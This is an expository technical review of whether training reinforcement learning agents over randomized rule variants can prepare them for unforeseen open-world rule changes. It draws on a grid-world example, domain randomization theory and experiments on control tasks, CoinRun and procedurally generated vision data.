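# Whether covering rule variants in training can anticipate open-world rule changes

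## What is training over rule variants, and what is an open-world rule change?

Training over rule variants means training a learning program in many versions of an environment, for example with more or less friction or with different keys for the same door, in the hope that the rules it encounters in use will resemble ones it has trained on. Roboticists have used forms of this method since the 1990s. An open-world rule change is a change to the rules in use that the designers did not specify when they built the training environments. Whether training over rule variants can prepare a program for such changes is disputed.

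### Agents, rewards and rules

Most of these programs are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Its policy maps what it has observed to what it does. Training adjusts the policy, now usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to raise the return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less in this sum.

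The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The model also assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition and reward functions stay the same over time. A rule change breaks this assumption. Here, a "rule" is anything that determines what an action does, which actions are possible, or what earns reward.

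Researchers describe many rule sets at once by adding a variable. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process, in which a context c selects the version of the environment. The context may be a random seed, a label or a list of physical parameters. Its value determines everything else about the process except the set of actions, which the survey holds constant. The context cannot change within an episode, because the transition function gives probability zero to any step that would alter it.

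The agent may or may not see c. If it cannot, it has to act well without knowing the rules or infer them from the effects of its actions. A policy with memory can infer them within a single episode without changing its weights, which is known as in-context adaptation. "Zero-shot" in the survey's title means that the agent gets no further training in the test environments.

The example used throughout is a grid world, a board of squares on which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal without stepping into lava. The generator, the program that produces the training environments, can vary three features: which of 4 key colours opens the door, which of 3 positions the door is in, and which of 2 lava layouts covers the floor. Each feature is an axis of variation. The context c is a triple of colour, position and layout, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 variants. After training, the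 agent encounters a door that needs two keys.

### The domain randomization objective

Domain randomization trains one policy on environments whose features the generator draws at random. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give its objective, which in the notation used so far is to find the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[\,R(\pi, c)\,]$$

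Here R(π, c) is the policy's expected return under the rules c, and p(c) is the probability that the generator draws c. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises R for a single environment, whereas training with randomization maximises the average of R over c. In the grid world, where all 24 variants are equally likely, J is the mean of their expected returns.

Because J is an average, a policy can fail under a rare c and still score well. A rule set that the generator never draws adds nothing to J, so the policy's behavior there is a by-product of training on other rules. The method therefore depends on an assumption about coverage. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states it as a formula, which requires the training distribution over environment parameters φ to give the real world's parameters a probability above zero. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*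 (2021) makes a similar assumption in its theory, where the simulator is a set of decision processes and one of them represents the real environment, though nobody knows which.

### Where the practice came from

Robotics had the most obvious need, because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous. Simulators are fast and safe, but they get friction, delays and sensors wrong, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. Muratore and colleagues trace the remedy to Nick Jakobi's work in the 1990s, which added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot. Jakobi later conjectured that controllers that were reliable under enough of this noise would transfer no matter how inaccurate the simulation was.

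The idea returned with deep learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude rendered images. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and angle, clutter on the table and image noise. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. This work varied appearance rather than rules, but others randomized physics in the same way. Tobin and colleagues cite a policy for pivoting a tool in a robot's gripper that was trained under random friction and delays and worked on the real robot.

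A second line of research used video games, where an agent that practises on one level tends to memorise it. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used a program to generate new levels during training. In some games, the agents could then handle new levels from the same program. Their performance on human-designed levels depended heavily on the design of the level generator. Kirk and colleagues count this kind of level generation as a form of domain randomization.

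Training over rule variants was attractive partly because it might spare an agent from having to adapt after the rules change. An unprepared agent has to notice that something is wrong, find out what, and correct its knowledge. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, lists separate components for monitoring, diagnosis and repair, and observes that nobody had yet combined them into one system. Balloch points out that retraining after a change requires collecting data from the changed world while the agent is performing badly in it, and that a network trained only on the new data may lose what it knew before. Wider training is simpler, and Balloch expects it to make an agent less sensitive to changes in general, even ones it has not seen. But Balloch also warns in the same dissertation that in complex settings the data and computing needed to make adaptation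 unnecessary may be unattainable.

Kirk and colleagues also raise a safety concern. In high-stakes settings, someone will want to verify or audit a policy before it runs, and an agent that keeps updating itself would need a new audit after each update. Even an agent that keeps learning must also perform tolerably well when it is first deployed.

### Four grades of test

How hard a test is depends on how the test environment relates to the training environments. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. Testing with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but never on the two together. Testing with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation.

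The grid world can illustrate the same distinctions if the designers withhold the two variants that pair a blue key with a door in the north wall (one per lava layout) and train on the other 22. This requires adding a fourth grade to the survey's three.

| Grade | Relation to training | Grid-world test | Term in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the trained range | Training covered the values and their combination | One of the 22 variants, with a new starting square | Interpolation |
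| New combination | Training covered each value, but not together | Blue key and north door | Combinatorial interpolation |
| Beyond the range | The axis varied, but never took this value | A fifth key colour | Extrapolation |
| New axis | The generator held the feature fixed or could not express it | A door that needs two keys | None of its own |

The survey separates ordered axes, such as friction, from unordered ones, such as colour. A policy trained on friction values down to 0.5 might extend a trend to 0.2. It has no such trend to follow from four colours to a fifth, and Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation on unordered axes as the hardest kind.

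The fourth grade goes further because the survey defines training and test contexts as subsets of one context set, so a test can differ from training only along dimensions that the set already has. The triple of colour, position and layout does not include the number of keys. An analyst can add that dimension afterwards, and the two-key door then becomes extrapolation on an axis where training covered only the value 1. The survey allows such additions, since it treats transfer from simulation to reality by putting real-world contexts into the set alongside the simulated ones. But the analyst must already know what to add. The fourth grade is therefore defined relative to the generator, not to the largest set that someone could write down later. Changes to the available actions need the fourth grade in any case, because the survey holds the action set constant.

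A new axis can be an ordinary change. Tobin and colleagues randomized nearly everything visible in their scenes but kept the table at one height, which made the estimation problem two-dimensional. A higher table would be a new axis for their network. Other new axes are features that a generator cannot express, such as lava that spreads while the agent walks, if the generator's program supports only stationary lava.

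### Open-world novelty

Researchers usually discuss changed rules under the term "novelty". In Langley's statement of the problem, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, an agent has adequate expertise for a range of environments and then a little experience of one in which "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance". The designers did not foresee these changes, which last long enough to be worth learning about. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into an area with unfamiliar kelp, strong currents and volcanic vents.

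*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) gives a more familiar example, the "house rules" a family uses for its own version of Monopoly. Under Balloch's later definition, the change must be sudden, previously unseen and impossible to anticipate.

Authors differ over which changes to include. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the grid-world toolkit that the two-key door comes from, leaves out changes to the reward. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) counts changed goals among eight types of novelty, which it illustrates with chess. In one example, rooks and bishops swap starting places; in another, all pieces move forward a square every three turns; in a third, a player wins by capturing one piece of each type. The eight types come from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from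 2019 to 2023. SAIL-ON separated the teams that designed agents from the teams that invented novelties, because in earlier work the same people had often done both and so knew which novelties to expect. Likewise, a held-out test on a new axis is only a stand-in for an open-world rule change, because the experimenter knew about the axis.

Novelty also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes another test environment, gives the example of a room whose layout flips. An agent that navigates by a remembered map gets lost, while one that steers by laser range-finding may not notice the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that work at a computer's command line. There, a novelty leaves the task unchanged but breaks an assumption that a successful run depended on, such as that the agent may write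 to a certain directory. In the grid world, the two-key door defeats an agent that fetches one key and walks to the door, but it would not defeat one that had learned to collect every key it saw. Holder and colleagues report a similar result from SAIL-ON, where some agents that could not adapt withstood a novelty because their approach did not depend on the details that changed.

When the rules change also matters. Peng and colleagues introduce new rules at the start of a game, without telling the agent, and NovGrid changes them when an episode resets. Domain randomization mostly follows the same schedule. Muratore and colleagues say that drawing new simulation parameters once per episode is the most common choice, though it lacks a rigorous justification. They also note that redrawing at every step can break a simulation. For example, if the cubes in a stack change size while the program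 runs, they overlap or separate. Some methods do redraw during an episode, and *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* treats the frequency as a setting to tune.

Langley's vehicle, however, crosses into strange water in the middle of a mission. The contextual model can represent such a switch only if c contains the whole schedule of changes, since c must stay constant. The timing of a change also matters to the agent. If the door starts to need two keys between episodes, the agent faces unfamiliar rules, but they are consistent from the first step. If the change comes after the agent has already opened the door with one key, its recent experience supports the wrong rule, and it has no reason to doubt that experience if rules never changed within an episode during training.

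### The argument under examination

The case against relying on rule variants for open-world changes runs as follows.

1. Designers must choose the axes, and the values along them, before training begins. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, describe the form and parameters of the training distribution as a design choice that people make, in earlier work by hand.
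2. Training on the generator's variants prepares a policy for the rules that the generator covers, and not for a change along an axis that it never varied.
3. Possible rule sets multiply with every axis, far beyond what training can sample.
4. Agents in use meet rule changes that nobody listed. Langley calls it inevitable that fielded systems will encounter situations where their expertise is incomplete or incorrect, and Singh and colleagues find the relevant dependencies of command-line tasks hard to enumerate in advance.
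5. Therefore training over rule variants cannot anticipate open-world rule changes, and it cannot take the place of detecting a change and repairing the agent's behaviour afterwards.

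## Why would randomization have to name the axes in advance?

J(π) depends only on the returns a policy earns under the rule sets that the generator draws. If two policies earn the same return under each of those rule sets, they have the same J(π), no matter how differently they act under other rule sets, so training to maximize J(π) does not favor either one.

This can easily happen in the grid world. Suppose that every board has keys of all four colours, the door shows its colour, and training covers all 24 variants. A "one-try" policy picks up the matching key, uses it on the door and walks to the goal. If the door stayed shut, it would keep pushing until the episode ended. A "retrying" policy does the same but goes back for another key if the door stays shut. In training the matching key always opens the door, so both policies take the same steps on every board and earn the same return.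 If the rule then changes so that the door needs the matching key plus any other, only the retrying policy opens it.

The policies differ only when the agent has used the right key and the door is still shut, and the generator cannot produce that situation. A designer could select for retrying by adding boards where one key is not enough, but would then have to name that axis in advance.

Larger systems have the same ambiguity. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. It gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging and genomics in which such predictors behaved very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that this ambiguity holds by definition, because an objective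 computed on training-domain data cannot determine performance outside that domain. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact example, in which a linear controller steers a system towards zero from a few starting states. When those states do not span the whole space, infinitely many controllers reach the lowest possible training cost. These controllers agree on the training states but can differ arbitrarily on states at right angles to them.

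Even when an agent has learned its training environment perfectly, its behaviour there may not show how it will act when the environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose success also depends on the patient's blood pressure. In the training environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and the system has learned exactly how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome occurs. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, B now works for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, while in the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. Someone who has observed the system only in its training environment can't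 tell which model it has learned or which treatment it will now choose.

### What the guarantees assume

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* proves a guarantee for randomized training, and the proof shows exactly where the list of variants comes in. The M decision processes in its simulator share their states, actions and rewards but differ in their transitions. Training draws from them uniformly and, by assumption, finds the policy π_DR with the highest average return, which may use everything it has observed so far in the episode. The sim-to-real gap is the return that a policy gives up in the real environment, written 𝓜*:

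$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

The first term is the best achievable return in the real environment and the second is the return of π. For a finite set of variants the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and the O hides a constant. D, the diameter, is an upper bound on the average number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. The reward for each step is at most 1, so the worst possible gap is H. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes lengthen. This happens because a policy with memory can use its early steps to work out which variant it is in. If every pair of variants differs clearly in at least one state and action, the bound grows only with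 the cube of log H.

The guarantee is weak for short tasks. With 24 variants, a diameter of 20 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound drops below H only when an episode lasts about 120 million steps. The diameter condition also excludes tasks where an agent can make a mistake it cannot undo, such as stepping into lava that ends the episode. Without that condition, the gap can be of order H.

For naming the axes, though, the assumption that matters is that 𝓜* belongs to the set. Suppose some policy loses at most C, compared with the best achievable return, in each of the M variants. Its losses then add up to at most MC. π_DR has the highest average return, so its losses add up to no more than that. No loss is negative, so π_DR loses at most MC in any single variant, including the real environment if it is in the set. If the real environment is outside the set, its loss is not part of the sum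 and the argument puts no limit on it. Tobin and colleagues made the same assumption when they hoped that reality would look like one more variation.

The theory also covers infinite sets, such as a continuous range of friction values. The generator will almost never draw the real value exactly, so the theorem requires that it sometimes draws a process close to the real one, and that the return of π_DR changes smoothly near the real process. These conditions cover friction values between the sampled ones, but not a two-key door, which doesn't lie between any of the 24 variants.

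Later guarantees relax other parts of the set-up. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) fit the distribution over simulator parameters to recordings from the real system, and prove that it converges on the true parameters as the amount of data grows. They still assume that the real system is one of the simulators. Their proof also requires the fitted simulators to give every recorded transition a probability above some fixed minimum. A recording in which the right key fails to open a door would violate this requirement, since all 24 variants give that event probability zero, so in this case the designers would at least find out that their set was too small.

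*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does allow the real system to lie outside the set. It aims to keep a quantity, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. It proves that the real quantity is at most the simulated average plus a penalty that grows with the distance between simulated and real dynamics. The guarantee therefore requires a bound on that distance, which simulation alone cannot provide. As a substitute, the method measures how much the randomized simulators' predictions of what happens next differ, and two real robots using it stayed within their safety limits. But simulators that share a fixed rule all predict the same result from it. All 24 variants predict that the matching key opens the door, so the measured difference is zero at the step where the two-key door behaves differently.

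Robots have run into such gaps. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The policy transferred only after the researchers improved the simulator's model of the actuators, which drive the joints, and randomized just the remaining uncertainty. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) has the agent stop when it seems to have left the training set, rather than trying to make that set cover the real world. This method limits how often the agent stops during training and how much it loses before it stops in a new environment, but it does not guarantee that the agent will complete the task.

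### When the agent cannot see which rule holds

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes the same lack of information from the agent's point of view. Many possible worlds are consistent with a limited set of training environments, and at test time the agent does not know which one it is in. This makes the task partially observed, even if the agent can see the whole board.

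Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so peeking is the worse choice in all of them and training favours the map. In a new zoo, its map-reading may succeed less than 95% of the time, which would make peeking the better choice.

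In the formal version, the training evidence leaves a probability distribution over possible worlds. Each test episode takes place in a world drawn from that distribution, and the agent isn't told which. The best policy generally needs memory, because the results of its own actions help identify the world. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to guess an image's label until it was right, losing a point for each mistake. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per image, so when it was wrong about a new image, it repeated that answer at every step. A version that moved on to its next most likely label, much like the retrying policy at a shut door, scored the same in training and better on new images.

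Some test-time failures can therefore be avoided without adding a new axis. Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, and the combination clearly beat a standard algorithm in three of four video games and matched it in the other. But their theory equates performance in the partially observed process with expected test performance only when the true world comes from the prior, the distribution the analysis starts with. If the prior gives two-key doors probability zero, no evidence will raise it, so the designer still has to list the possibilities, in the prior instead of the generator.

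Even listing a rule in advance does not help an agent that cannot tell when the rule applies. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a single policy should be optimal in every environment of a benchmark. They show that a hidden parameter can break this principle, using a simulated robot that observes the positions and velocities of its joints. The robot cannot work out the strength of gravity from one such observation. The best action differs between low and high gravity, so no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be optimal in both. Training for the best average performance across both produces a compromise. Designers can restore the principle by showing the agent the parameter or by giving it a history from which to infer the parameter.

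One-key and two-key doors that look alike pose the same problem. An agent holding the matching key should walk to the door if one key is enough and fetch another if it is not. Always collecting two keys would open both kinds of door but waste steps on every one-key board, so training on those boards selects against the habit when later rewards count for less. Training neither penalizes nor rewards retrying.

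That would change if the agent couldn't see the door's colour. It would then have to try keys until one worked, and retrying would help on about three boards in four. The habit of retrying could carry over to the two-key door, although the generator had never varied the number of keys. So varying a named axis can prepare an agent for changes along an unnamed one, but a designer who hasn't thought of the second axis can't know that it will.

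### An older form of the worry

The difficulty of listing what might matter is older than domain randomization. McCarthy's *Circumscription* revisits a 1959 proposal for a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from common-sense knowledge. To deduce that a rowboat will get it across a river, the program needs premises stating that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, and McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. The section *Missionaries and Cannibals* illustrates it with a listener who, given the river-crossing puzzle, proposes using a bridge and then objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy doubts that probabilities would help, because people usually settle on the normal reading of the puzzle without setting up a sample space that includes sea monsters. A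 generator's p(c) has the same limitation, because it assigns probability only to features that its design can express. McCarthy instead has the program assume by default that the boat will work unless something prevents it, conclude from the known facts that nothing does, and withdraw that conclusion if a new fact contradicts it. The retrying policy treats keys in roughly this way.

### Why behaviour outside the training set is not arbitrary

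Many policies tie on the training objective, but it does not follow that training picks among them at random, and there are good reasons to think it does not.

Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees from the structure of a contextual decision process alone, because one can always construct new contexts that defeat anything learned from the old ones. They compare this to the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no algorithm can solve every problem well without strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues in response that the problems people care about share much more structure than a fair sample of all possible problems would, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. Rule changes often have such structure too. A two-key door is still a door that opens with keys, and most of what an agent has learned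 about the board remains true. But a bias towards simple solutions can also mislead an agent, since the one-try policy is arguably simpler than the retrying one.

Razin and colleagues measured such a bias in their linear systems. What a controller does from unseen starting states depends on which states it passes through during training, including those it reaches while it is still bad at the task. If training never leaves the span of the original starting states, the controller learns nothing about the rest of the space. In a system built so that a single starting state leads through every direction of the space, the controller's error on unseen starting states is at most 4(n − 1)²/(H + n)² times that of a controller that ignores them, where n is the number of dimensions and H is the number of steps. With 5 dimensions and 20 steps, that is about a tenth. Their experiments showed similar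 effects in nonlinear systems with neural networks. All of this work tested new starting states under unchanged rules, so it supports the reply only indirectly.

Something similar could happen in the grid world. Early in training, an agent will sometimes bring the wrong key, find the door shut and earn a reward only after fetching another. If this habit survives, the final policy will also fetch another key when the first one fails. These early mistakes may make that outcome likely, even though the objective does not require it.

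The strongest theoretical case for wide randomization comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). It proves that any agent that keeps its losses small across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Such a model could help with tasks the agent never trained on. But the theorem applies to agents that already cope with many changes, and a model learned from boards where one key was always enough need not represent the number of keys.

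An outside observer's uncertainty about how an AI will behave in a new environment is also limited. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out an action in advance, and that this is easier when the conditions imposed by the change were already common in training. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out either treatment, but the data narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A from between −100 and +100 percentage points to between −40 and +80.

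The second premise of the case against rule variants, that training prepares a policy only for rules the generator covers, is therefore correct about guarantees. To guarantee good performance after a change, designers must include the change in the set of covered rules or bound its distance from that set, and both require some idea of what might change. But the premise does not imply that agents will fail on every axis left out. How often they fail depends on which of the tied policies training tends to produce, and that has to be measured on trained agents.

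## How do randomized agents handle new settings of rules that were varied?

Trained agents' failure rates are easiest to measure on the rules that the generator varied. If randomized agents struggled with new settings of these rules, there would be little reason to trust them with unfamiliar rules. In experiments, they usually cope well with new values from the trained range if they have trained on enough values. In some tasks they do worse beyond that range, and agents that do well on average within it can still fail severely in some settings.

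### Six control tasks

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early controlled comparison on six simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar, it drives a car up a hill. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link pendulum, and in Pendulum, it holds a single one upright. In HalfCheetah, it has to make a two-legged robot walk 20 metres, and in Hopper, it has to do the same with a one-legged robot. The researchers could vary two or three physical parameters in each task, such as the mass of the pole or the friction of the joints, while the rewards stayed the same.

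Each task came in three versions. The fixed version always used the default parameters. The random version drew each parameter from an interval around its default at the start of every episode. The extreme version drew each parameter from just below or just above that interval. For example, the pendulum's length and mass were both 1 in the fixed version and between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version. In the extreme version, each was either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5. The extreme version moved every parameter outside the random range at once, so the study never tested a pendulum with an unusual length and an ordinary mass.

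Most agents trained for 15,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes with no further learning. Packer and colleagues summarised the percentage of successful episodes in three scores. The default score is for training and testing on the fixed version, and the interpolation score is for training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean:

$$\text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{FR} \times S_{FE} \times S_{RE}}$$

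S is a success rate. Its first subscript is the version used in training and its second is the version used in testing (F for fixed, R for random and E for extreme). Only the last factor, S_RE, measures randomized agents, because the other two come from agents trained on a single set of parameters.

Averaged over the six tasks, a standard algorithm called PPO scored 78.2% on default, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation. The researchers also tested EPOpt, a training scheme from *EPOpt* (2016) that concentrates on the hardest environments. Instead of the average return J(π), it maximises the average over the worst fraction ε of the environments drawn:

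$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\,[\,R(\pi,c) \mid R(\pi,c) \le y\,], \quad \text{where } P(R(\pi,c) \le y) = \varepsilon$$

The program ran 100 episodes per round, each with newly drawn parameters. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, it updated the policy using only the 10 episodes with the lowest reward in each round. The table shows the results for both methods with a simple network without memory.

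| Task | PPO, default | PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 87% | 73% | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| CartPole | 100% | 100% | 86% | 99% | 74% |
| HalfCheetah | 97% | 95% | 39% | 99% | 53% |
| Hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 84% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 32% | 0% | 77% | 55% |

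### New draws from the trained range

The interpolation column measures how well agents handle new settings drawn from the range they trained on. In CartPole, PPO balanced the pole every time, whatever the force, length and mass. In HalfCheetah, it did almost as well as in the fixed version, but in Hopper its success rate fell from 86% to 40%.

The fall in Hopper reflects the difficulty of learning one policy for the whole range in 15,000 episodes. It does not mean that the agent learned some settings and then failed on new ones, because the random version drew new parameters for every episode, so the agent met new settings throughout training. Pendulum distorts the averages in a different way, because PPO never learned even the fixed version. A2C, the other standard algorithm in the study, scored 100% on the fixed pendulum and 99.9% on the random one.

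EPOpt raised PPO's average interpolation score from 70.6% to 85.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from Hopper and Pendulum, where results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 29 and 39 percentage points. A2C combined with EPOpt mostly failed to learn, averaging 8% on interpolation, compared with 77% for A2C alone. Training on the hardest draws can therefore help an agent that is neglecting them, but it can also leave an agent with too little it can learn from.

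Because Packer and colleagues never reused a setting, their study could not show how many settings an agent needs. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines features such as the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, from which it played about 2 million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table compares success on the training levels with success on new levels from the same program, for a small network and a deeper one.

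| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

In CoinRun, the deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels before it did nearly as well on new levels as on familiar ones, and the small network needed about 16,000. The number needed also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent could see only nearby squares and needed memory, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap shrank to about one percentage point with 64,000 training mazes. In a larger version of CoinRun with coins scattered over platforms, the gap had nearly closed by 6,400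 training levels.

These games mostly vary the layout of a level rather than what actions do, so they are only indirect evidence about rules. But they show that even after a designer has named the right axis, training has to draw enough values from it. The program varied the same features for the agent with 100 levels as for the agent with 16,000, yet the first agent largely memorised its levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to 16 games, in which programs also select the artwork and set when and where characters appear. It describes mastering any of these games as learning a policy that is robust across all axes of variation.

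Making the ranges very wide can cause agents to learn more slowly and perform worse. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) randomized the background colour of CartPole, which has no effect on the rules. An agent trained on an eighth of all possible colours learned more slowly than one trained on a plain white background. An agent trained on half of all colours performed worse, and its scores varied considerably between backgrounds within its training range. In a car-racing game where the colour could take any value, agents trained with ordinary randomization and with a version of EPOpt both failed to learn.

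Their alternative was to train on a single background while penalising the network whenever its internal representation of a scene changed with the colour. This worked across the whole range in both games. Slaoui and colleagues justify it with a bound on how far the expected return η can differ between two versions of the scenery, φ₁ and φ₂:

$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \lVert \varphi_1 - \varphi_2 \rVert_\infty$$

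Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and K measures how strongly the policy's choices change as the image changes. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy that ignores the background colour has a K of zero, so it earns the same return on every background. The proof, though, requires each action to have the same effect in both versions. This is true when only the colour changes, but not when friction changes or a door needs a different key. An agent may have to act differently to succeed after such rule changes, so a designer cannot simply train it to ignore them.

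### Failures hidden inside the range

All the results so far are averages over random draws, which can hide failures on rare draws, and random testing may miss those failures altogether. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) used search programs to look for such failures. Their networks do computer vision and take no actions, but the training has the same form as domain randomization, with a generator that turns randomly drawn parameters into an image and its correct answer.

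Nugent and Deng built generators for three kinds of task: estimating which way a curved surface faces at each point of an image, marking the pixels that belong to a chair, and locating the joints of a human figure in a furnished room. The generators had between 13 and 69 parameters, which controlled features like lighting, layout and body pose. They restricted the parameters so that a viewer could work out the answer from every image. For example, the program never hid most of a chair behind another object. Each network trained on about 5 million images.

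After training, the researchers ran six search methods on each network, with a million images per method. Most of these methods generate images in batches, using the images that produce the largest errors to choose the next batch. The researchers also tested each network on the images that had caused the largest errors in the others. With ordinary random training, the largest error found on each task was nearly 50 times the median. On the surface task, the median error was 0.89 degrees and the largest was 43.4 degrees on average across five networks. On the pose task, the median was 16 mm and the largest was 742 mm.

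Random testing missed these failures. The largest error in a million randomly drawn images was 8.2 degrees on the surface task and 198 mm on the pose task. Surface errors above 8.2 degrees therefore almost certainly occur in fewer than 5 images per million. Even if each of those errors were 43 degrees, they would add only about 0.0002 degrees to the average. The whole training run would contain about 25 such images, which would have almost no influence on an objective that averages over 5 million. A network can thus score very well on its training objective and still have severe failures inside its range.

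Giving more weight to difficult images helped only a little, because the method still depends on random draws to supply them, and the worst ones almost never appear. One method that Nugent and Deng tested applies the idea behind EPOpt by training on only the worst 13 images in each random batch of 256. It reduced the largest error from 43.4 to 38.4 degrees on the surface task and from 742 to 691 mm on the pose task.

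The paper's own method uses 16 search programs during training to find images the current network gets wrong, and these supply 224 of the 256 images in each batch. The largest errors fell to 27 degrees and 389 mm, while the median errors rose to 1.7 degrees and 27 mm. The results were not consistent across runs. In a repeat of the surface experiment with 15 networks, 2 still had errors above 40 degrees. On the images that caused those errors, networks from other runs of the same method had an average error of 15.7 degrees. Training runs that differed only in their random seed therefore had different weaknesses, so the underspecification described earlier also occurs inside the trained range.

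A search like this can find failures but cannot rule them out. Nugent and Deng show that however many images a search has checked, there could be a network on which the next image reveals a much larger error. The design of the generator also affects what a search finds. In an early version of the chair task, changing an object's position also changed its colour unpredictably, which made it hard for a search to improve step by step. In that version, searching one network at a time found much smaller errors than testing each network on the others' worst images.

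Applying the same idea to rules can also produce impossible tasks. If a search program could place lava freely in the grid world, the worst board it found might be one where no agent can reach the door. Nugent and Deng point out that reinforcement learning methods that search for hard levels avoid this by maximising regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's return. An impossible board has zero regret because no policy could do better.

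### New combinations

When parameters are continuous, almost every episode has a new combination of mass, length and force. The good interpolation scores in CartPole and HalfCheetah therefore show that agents can handle combinations close to ones they have trained on. CoinRun levels are new combinations in much the same way, because each one arranges familiar obstacles and sections in a different order.

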